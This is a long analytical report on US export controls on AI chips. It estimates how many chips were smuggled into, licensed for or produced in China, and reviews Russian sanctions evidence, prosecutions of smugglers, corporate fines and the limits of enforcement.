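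The goods reached Russia by new routes. Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper group, examined Russian customs records for the rest of 2022 and found that three quarters of the larger shipments of American chips came from Hong Kong or mainland China. The economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose most for goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. This rerouted trade replaced only a small part of Russia's lost trade with the West.

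Spending is a poor guide to quantity because Russia had to pay higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by only 9 per cent for everyone else. If that mark-up applied to all battlefield goods, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean that Russia received about half the former quantity (0.9 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). The two studies cover different goods and years, so the true figure could be quite different, but dollar totals alone understate the effect of the controls.

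Even a halving of Russia's chip imports might not have reduced its missile production. A missile needs a few dozen chips, and the government can supply missile factories first and let carmakers go without.

### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury punish any foreign bank that handled significant payments for Russia's war industry. The Treasury could freeze the bank's American assets or close its correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to settle payments in dollars. Such penalties on third parties are called secondary sanctions.

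The order threatened middlemen that had a lot to lose. Suppose a Chinese bank earns $100,000 in fees from a Russian customer and its dollar business is worth $1 billion. The bank should drop the customer if it thinks keeping the customer creates more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its dollar business.

Many Chinese and Turkish banks began to refuse Russian payments or hold them for weeks while staff checked what the money was for. China's exports to Russia were about 16 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year before, and 14 per cent lower in April. Turkey's fell by about a third in the first quarter. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment found that China's monthly sales to Russia of the goods most useful for weapons fell from over 600 million dollars in December 2023 to roughly half that in the spring. The Treasury got this result without blacklisting any Chinese bank, as Schelling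 would have hoped from a threat held in reserve.

The fall didn't last. Russian importers turned to small regional banks with little dollar business, and to payment agents who charged as much as 6 per cent. The Treasury widened the order in June 2024, and payments stalled again that summer. Still, China's total exports to Russia were about 4 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2023. This roughly matches the earlier model of middlemen, which predicts that large, exposed firms leave, firms with little to lose replace them, and the buyer pays more.

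The order had an effect, but its size is uncertain. China's exports in March 2023 were unusually high after its pandemic restrictions ended, which makes March 2024 look worse by comparison. Russian buyers may have stocked up in December 2023, which would exaggerate the drop that Sher found. The order also applied to every foreign bank on the same day, so there are no unthreatened banks to compare with. The best sign that the threat itself mattered is that trade in military goods fell much further than total trade.

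The Russian case suggests that denial plus punishment works better than denial alone, at least for some months. This may carry over to AI chips better than the small size of weapons parts would suggest, because an order for servers worth 100 million dollars normally has to go through a bank, while a broker can pay for a box of microcontrollers in cash.

### Estimates of smuggled AI chips

Large-scale smuggling of AI chips is recent. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy analyst, told a House committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of it before the second round of controls in October 2023. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him about large operations.

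The first detailed estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large numbers of servers and send some of them on to China. They gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range of plausible values, then sampled repeatedly from those ranges by computer to produce a spread of totals.

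As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can list the same chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, made a larger estimate in April 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways.

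On the export side, they added up every shipment that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The final estimate depends almost entirely on this guess, because each known chip represents four smuggled chips if investigators find a quarter of them, but ten if they find a tenth.

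On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Those assumptions give a market of anywhere from under 8,000 chips to 1.8 million.

The median estimate was 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. The closeness of these figures is limited evidence that they are right, because the two sides share some of their cases and much of their reporting. Epoch AI's method of combining them also narrowed the range, giving a lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than the lower limit on either side. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

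Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the export-side database, and the second is now doubtful. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) recounts that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025, but later said that it had located "substantially" all. If so, about 110,000 H100-equivalents drop out of the database, though Epoch AI's model already allowed for the chance that the missing chips had never reached China. But Grunewald also cites a claim by two acquaintances of a former Megaspeed executive that she helped move some 240,000 banned chips into China.

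The similarity of the published estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share inputs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, starting from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for the Chinese side of its estimate. A mistake in the CNAS estimate of how much a typical dealer sells could affect all three.

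Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has to lie to Malaysian officials but has less reason to lie to Chinese ones, since selling these chips inside China is legal. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy between 130,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap has innocent explanations, since two customs services often disagree about the same trade. For example, when goods stop in Hong Kong, one side may record where they were made while the other records where they went next.

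Estimates based on shipment records that name the product are far lower. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million, or fewer than a thousand H100-equivalents. It had only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named, so its count would miss servers that smugglers labeled as tea or toys.

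US officials have given a minimum estimate without explaining how they reached it. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that operators in western China were building data centres for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and that US officials now believe China has already smuggled that many "and more", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The officials are anonymous, and the figure was originally the number of chips planned for the data centres. Depending on the model, 115,000 chips could be equivalent to between 115,000 and about 290,000 H100s, since a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

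Nvidia disputes that any of this is important. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it a drop in the bucket. Court cases include only the smugglers whom prosecutors have caught. The share also depends on the denominator, since Epoch AI's 660,000 would be only 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but about a third of China's. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

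### Licensed chips and delivered chips

The best-known figure on lawful sales counts the chips approved for sale, which may not all have been sold. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to House records described in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approved chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, which have about a third more processing power than the H200s. The approvals therefore amount to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in the previous two years.

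Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. In February 2026 the Commerce official who oversees export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but none had received a delivery. In July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that shipments had begun but were very few. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, less than 5 per cent of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to a company statement quoted in Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

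Both the United States and China limit these sales. In July 2025, the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to satisfy the controls, and China then restricted imports of it. A lack of orders therefore can't be attributed to American controls alone, and licence totals reflect only what the United States would allow.

China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. Epoch AI converts those purchases to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

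The 220,000 figure understates what China bought because that conversion is based only on peak speed. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so an H20 counts as about 15 per cent of an H100. But the H20 has more and faster memory than a standard H100. Answering users' questions often depends more on memory than on peak speed, so an H20 can come close to an H100 at that work or even beat it.

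### Renting abroad

None of the smuggling estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Capacity here means electrical power, and some of it runs storage or ordinary websites. A company that used 100 megawatts entirely for H100 servers could run about 70,000 of the chips.

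Nobody has published a count of the chips China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates that China's own compute in 2026 is less than 5 per cent of America's, and that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60 per cent to it. The percentage gain is large because China's base is small. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China owns 5, renting 3 more would give China a 60 per cent increase.

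Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's compute. His share would mean that Chinese companies rent roughly half a million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025, and King's 60 per cent would mean more than a million. King's figure describes what could be happening, and both figures depend on assumptions about how much cloud capacity Chinese customers use.

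### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the foundry SMIC makes most of the processors at their core. TSMC made some of the earlier ones, and American officials have been investigating its role.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* gives 200,000 Ascend 910B chips for 2025, assuming SMIC made no more than it did in 2024. An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's processing power, so these would equal fewer than 70,000 H100s. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its stronger 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. At three quarters of an H100 each, those would equal around 450,000 H100s. The 600,000 figure was Huawei's target, though, and a shortage of high-bandwidth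 memory could prevent the company from reaching it.

Cost is another limit. According to a commentary from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips per wafer. Software is also a handicap. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

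The table shows the main quantities on one scale. Some rows overlap and they cover different periods, so adding them up would not give a valid total.

| Source of compute | Reported quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 chips | about 100,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024–25 (Epoch AI) | 466,000 chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Smuggled by October 2026 (US officials) | more than 115,000 chips | at least 115,000 |
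| Malaysia–China customs gap, 2024–25 (Juniewicz) | 3.2 billion dollars | 130,000 to 180,000 |
| H20s sold lawfully, 2024 to April 2025 | almost 18 billion dollars | 220,000 |
| H200s and MI325Xs licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 chips | 0.9 to 1.2 million |
| H200s delivered by November 2026 (Grunewald) | 40,000 chips | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910B output, 2025 | 200,000 chips | under 70,000 |
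| Ascend 910C target for 2026 | 600,000 chips | about 450,000 |
| Rented abroad | no count | perhaps 0.5 to more than 1 million |

### China's total against America's

Epoch AI's percentages imply that China owned about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or 9 per cent of the world's roughly 22 million. If American companies owned three quarters of the total, China had about 12 per cent as many as they did.

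Business Standard's *US lawmaker urges tighter AI chip exports to curb China's military edge* (2025) reports that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, has proposed holding China's AI compute to 10 per cent of America's. By this estimate China was slightly above his limit, and further above it counting rented chips. King's lower figure of 5 per cent is for 2026. For 1.9 million to be under 5 per cent, American companies would need more than 38 million. That is possible, because the world's stock has been more than doubling each year and most of the new chips go to American companies.

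It is more useful to compare smuggling with what China would have bought without the controls. Before them, China accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be 4.4 million H100-equivalents. China had lawfully bought or made only about 1.2 million, which leaves a shortfall of 3.2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a fifth of that shortfall, and its upper limit equals half.

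This estimate is crude. Without controls, Chinese companies might have grown faster and bought more than a fifth, or Beijing might have pushed them to buy from Huawei anyway. Factories could not meet demand for much of this period, so American buyers got many of the chips that China didn't, which widened the gap by adding to American supply as well as reducing China's. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for leakage to have cancelled out the controls.

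### The claim that the controls are futile

People who call the controls futile rely more on what Chinese developers do with the chips they have than on the number of chips. In *Whack-a-Chip* (November 2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent had released with its training code. Tencent wrote in its notes that it had trained the model on H20s. The code was consistent with this, because it used communication software that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips don't support, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. Hunyuan-Large matched or beat the best openly available models of the time on several standard tests.

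That is good evidence that the 2023 threshold left China a useful chip, but weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because Tencent had bought the H20s lawfully and in bulk. Gupta and colleagues say that an H20 offers three quarters of the performance of an H100, but its peak speed is nearer 15 per cent of the H100's. By the lower figure, Tencent's engineering looks more impressive, but it may also have needed more chips.

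Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further, arguing that scarcity has helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just released models it said it had trained with a fraction of the usual computing power. (Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors.) Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek's engineers more efficient, but the company published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to far more chips, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with 100,000 H100s. Moolenaar's committee says that H20s played a crucial role in DeepSeek's best-known model, which would mean that legal supply contributed to the model as much as scarcity did.

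### The claim that scarcity slows Chinese AI

By contrast, the Asia Society commentary cites Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their former level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service has often slowed or failed. Chinese executives say computing power is the main limit on their ability to compete.

These are signs of a shortage, but American companies show them too. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its paid ChatGPT service in November 2023 for much the same reason, although no one had denied it chips. Showing that the controls caused Zhipu's trouble would require evidence that Chinese companies run short more often or more severely than American ones with similar demand, and no one has published that comparison.

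Prices are better evidence, though they are mixed. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which is about the mark-up that Russia pays. Nobody would pay that if legal chips were plentiful. Yet the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, when some Chinese data centres were half empty. Chips seem to have become scarcer since then, as more people began to use Chinese models. Companies asked for licences to ship 3.4 million chips in six months, with nearly twice the compute that China owned, although an application costs little and some may have been speculative.

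A shortage of chips should limit serving customers more than training models, for the reasons of scale given earlier, and the evidence fits that. Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong models while struggling to serve everyone who wants to use them. Denial therefore seems to reduce the number of chips China gets, and the resulting scarcity seems to slow its AI services, though it is unproven that scarcity also slows research.

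### What the data can't settle

The US government could narrow some of these ranges without any new technology. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that exporters file details of every shipment electronically, and that BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read the filings. Outsiders can't, for commercial and security reasons. The filings record what left the United States but not where a chip is now. Even BIS may lose track of chips once a distributor has sold them to one of hundreds of small resellers abroad.

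No public estimate breaks down the chips by who uses them in China. With a total of 660,000, the armed forces could have all the chips they want, or almost none because internet companies outbid them. For a policy whose main aim is military, not knowing who uses the chips matters more than the uncertainty about the total.

The effect of any particular enforcement measure is the hardest thing to estimate from the numbers. In 2025, according to OODA Loop, people in the industry said that American pressure had made smuggling more difficult, and some Chinese engineers began carrying suitcases of hard drives to data centres abroad. Yet Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled that year, from about 160,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. These accounts may both be true, because the H20 ban that April made smuggled chips more valuable just as prosecutors were making them riskier to handle,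 and each smuggled chip was also more powerful than the year before. The effect of enforcement is easier to isolate in Russia's trade, where Washington added a new threat in December 2023 to controls that were already in place, than in the Chinese trade, where the law, the chips and the penalties have all kept changing together.

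## Court and agency records: penalties for smugglers and companies

Prosecutors' records describe particular deals in detail because prosecutors have to find out who moved a shipment of chips and what it cost them, which trade data can't show. Since August 2025 the US Justice Department has brought at least six criminal cases over AI chips meant for China, against sixteen people. Most of them have not been tried, so the claims against them are still allegations.

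### Maximum penalties and actual sentences

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Prosecutors often add other charges, such as smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, and money laundering, which carries up to 20.

BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial or proof that the exporter meant to break the law. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $375,000, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which stops the company from sending or receiving any goods the export rules cover. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years.

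Losing export privileges can be far worse than a fine. In April 2018 BIS denied them to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow. Lifting the ban gave other large companies reason to think they could also negotiate their way out of one.

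Smugglers of AI chips have so far received sentences far below the legal maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day qualifies a prisoner for time off for good behaviour, so he may serve about ten months. This is only one case, and judges may be harsher in larger ones. Still, a trader who reads that a defendant "faces 20 years" learns very little about his own likely sentence.

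### The Houston conviction

Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the case in December as part of Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The scheme received more than $50 million from China. The local US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

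Hsu's chips travelled through Singapore and Malaysia, and prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the US attorney's statement that law enforcement kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving. Gatekeeper therefore denied the buyers about two thirds of the chips by value and also punished the seller.

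The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, so the punishment had to fall on Hsu. He faced up to 10 years in prison, and his sentencing was due in February 2026.

Agents also arrested Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring in related schemes. Both were in custody that December, but neither had been convicted. In Gong's case, an undercover agent had watched workers put false labels on chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

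### Super Micro, Greg Lui and Taiwan

In the Super Micro case, agents arrested the suspects long after many of the servers had left the country. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, the Justice Department accused three men of using a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer for American-made servers. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the false customer and on to China.

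The $2.5 billion in most headlines is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The total diverted over the two years should lie between these two figures.

The case also suggests that inspections can be fooled. The manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the customer in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the conspirators allegedly prepared replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection, and cameras recorded them doing it. The Justice Department has not explained what first raised suspicion.

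Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026. The agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* in Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes gives his next court date as May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

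Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. He is accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The indictment relies on bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In one email, an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers from a $7.6 million order had gone on to China. If every server in the scheme cost the same as those, about $280,000, and held eight chips, the scheme moved about 8,500 chips, or a little over 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

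Several reports treated the arrest as proof of guilt. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds "for smuggling" in its headline, as though a court had already convicted Lui. Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* is more careful and lists the maximum sentence for each charge, 50 years in total. Even if a jury convicts him on every count, the court can't make him return servers that have been running in China for two years.

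Taiwan has begun its own prosecutions. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, alleging that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold about 600 chips. The case also matters because American courts can't easily reach people who stay in Taiwan, as Chang's absence shows.

### An order that the seller refused

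Another American case concerns servers that never shipped. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, in the name of a company in Thailand. They paid more than $20 million in advance. The seller noticed that Zheng's own company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included in the emails. The chipmaker then tried and failed to confirm who would use the chips. The sale fell through, and so did a second order for 500 servers the next spring.

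Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026, more than two years after the first order. If the allegations are true, two private companies had by then kept 600 restricted servers out of China without help from the police. The theory of middlemen predicts this when a supplier has more to lose than it can earn from the sale, though the seller may just have been careful.

The messages in the case are rare evidence of how likely smugglers think they are to be caught. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a draft sales pitch because mentioning China would attract the government's attention. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people much the same thing, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them. He seems to have known the law well and thought the risk was small. He had some reason to think so, because no one had been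 convicted of smuggling AI chips as of March 2024, when the messages were sent.

### Fines on companies

A large company can't disappear the way a shell company can, and it can pay a penalty. BIS has reached several settlements with American chip-industry firms since 2023, but none of those described below concerned AI chips themselves.

| Company and year | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a share of those sales |
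|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17 million of silicon wafers to an affiliate of SMIC | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 million of chip-design tools, mainly to a Chinese military university | $140 million | 310% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC | $252 million | 200% |

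The differences in penalties are partly deliberate. GlobalFoundries reported its own mistake, and BIS fines companies much less when they do so. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, and its total includes the Justice Department's share. Seagate kept supplying Huawei after its two competitors had stopped, but its fine was still a small fraction of the legal maximum.

BIS said that Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit on the sales. If Seagate had expected that fine and no other harm, the sales would have been worth making unless the chance of being caught was nearly one in two or higher. Applied Materials faced a stronger deterrent. If its profit was 30 per cent of sales, it earned about $38 million and paid a $252 million penalty, so the sales were worth making only if the chance of being caught was below about 15 per cent. But the penalty is less than 1 per cent of the company's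 annual revenue. Shareholders may barely notice it, and the manager who approved the shipments may have left years before it was imposed.

TSMC could face a larger penalty than any of these. In late 2024 a Canadian research firm took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC, which had apparently supplied the chip to a Chinese design company, Sophgo, stopped deliveries and informed the US government. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the fine could reach 1 billion dollars or more. The case appears to be still open. A fine is the only realistic punishment, because a ban on TSMC's exports would hurt Nvidia and nearly everyone else who uses advanced chips.

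### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without going to court. On 23 November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and six companies it linked to Megaspeed. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that an entry on the list does not prove a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Chinese technology group Alibaba says BIS mistakenly listed its Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the six.

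The listing came late. The Commerce Department had opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS took another seventeen months to list the company. It had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained about the delay over Megaspeed.

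Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an entry to goods made abroad with American technology, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. It adds that BIS will now refuse Megaspeed's applications by default, whereas the new rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries only requires case-by-case decisions. The reply is convincing for advanced chips, but McGuire seems to be right about weaker ones.

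The listing probably denied Megaspeed little, since its main supplier had already cut it off. The listing also doesn't take away any chips the company owns. Its main use is to warn other cloud companies, but the warning is weak because it came more than two years into an investigation and only after a public scandal.

### What Nvidia says it knew

US authorities have penalized companies for export violations involving other technology. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle Commerce Department allegations that it had shipped hard drives to Huawei without the required licenses. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip design tools to a Chinese military university.

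Jensen Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been smuggled but attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that it had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked.

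These answers are hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier statements. In May 2025, the month investigators asked for the Megaspeed records, he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*. By then, prosecutors in Singapore had already charged executives of another Nvidia customer. In November 2025, five months after the no-sale decision, he again said the company had found no diversion. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024" but couldn't remember when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

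None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law. A criminal conviction requires proof that the company acted wilfully, so the less a seller knows about its customers' customers, the safer it is from conviction. The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule is meant to reverse that incentive.

Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. It made these changes within weeks of the scandal, after playing down the problem for a year and a half, even though BIS had not fined it. It had more to fear from the stricter chip laws Congress was considering and from losing its export licences. Pressure on a large supplier can therefore work quickly, but it is too early to tell whether the new posts will lead Nvidia to turn away more customers who look suspicious.

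### Inspectors and informants

BIS has little money and few staff for this work. Congress gave the whole agency about $191 million in 2025 and $235 million for 2026, both less than half the value of the servers that allegedly left for China in those few weeks of 2025. The agency has fewer than 600 staff, who also handle licences for everything else on the control list, from machine tools to aircraft parts. About a dozen of its officers work abroad as inspectors. When CNAS examined chip smuggling in 2025, one officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

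More inspectors would help, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that visits do little unless inspectors can tell a working server from an imitation.

People inside a smuggling operation know more about it than any inspector. The Treasury already pays rewards for information about money laundering and sanctions breaches, but no comparable programme covers export controls as such. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be at least $25 million.

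Suppose that twenty people know enough about an operation to report it, counting drivers and warehouse workers, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of them reports rises to 33 per cent. Large operations need more people, so they should fear informants most. The bill's weakness is that a percentage of a fine is worth nothing if the government can't collect the fine. An employee of a big server maker could become rich by reporting their employer, but someone who reported a company like Hao Global might get very little.

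### The chance of being caught

Nobody has measured how likely a smuggler is to be caught, but the cases can be used for a rough estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be worth between $12 billion and $16.5 billion at the prices in its cases. The chips that reached China in the Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases were worth about $0.9 billion if only the $510 million in Super Micro servers crossed the border, or about $2.9 billion if all $2.5 billion did. That is between 5 and 24 per cent of the estimated total.

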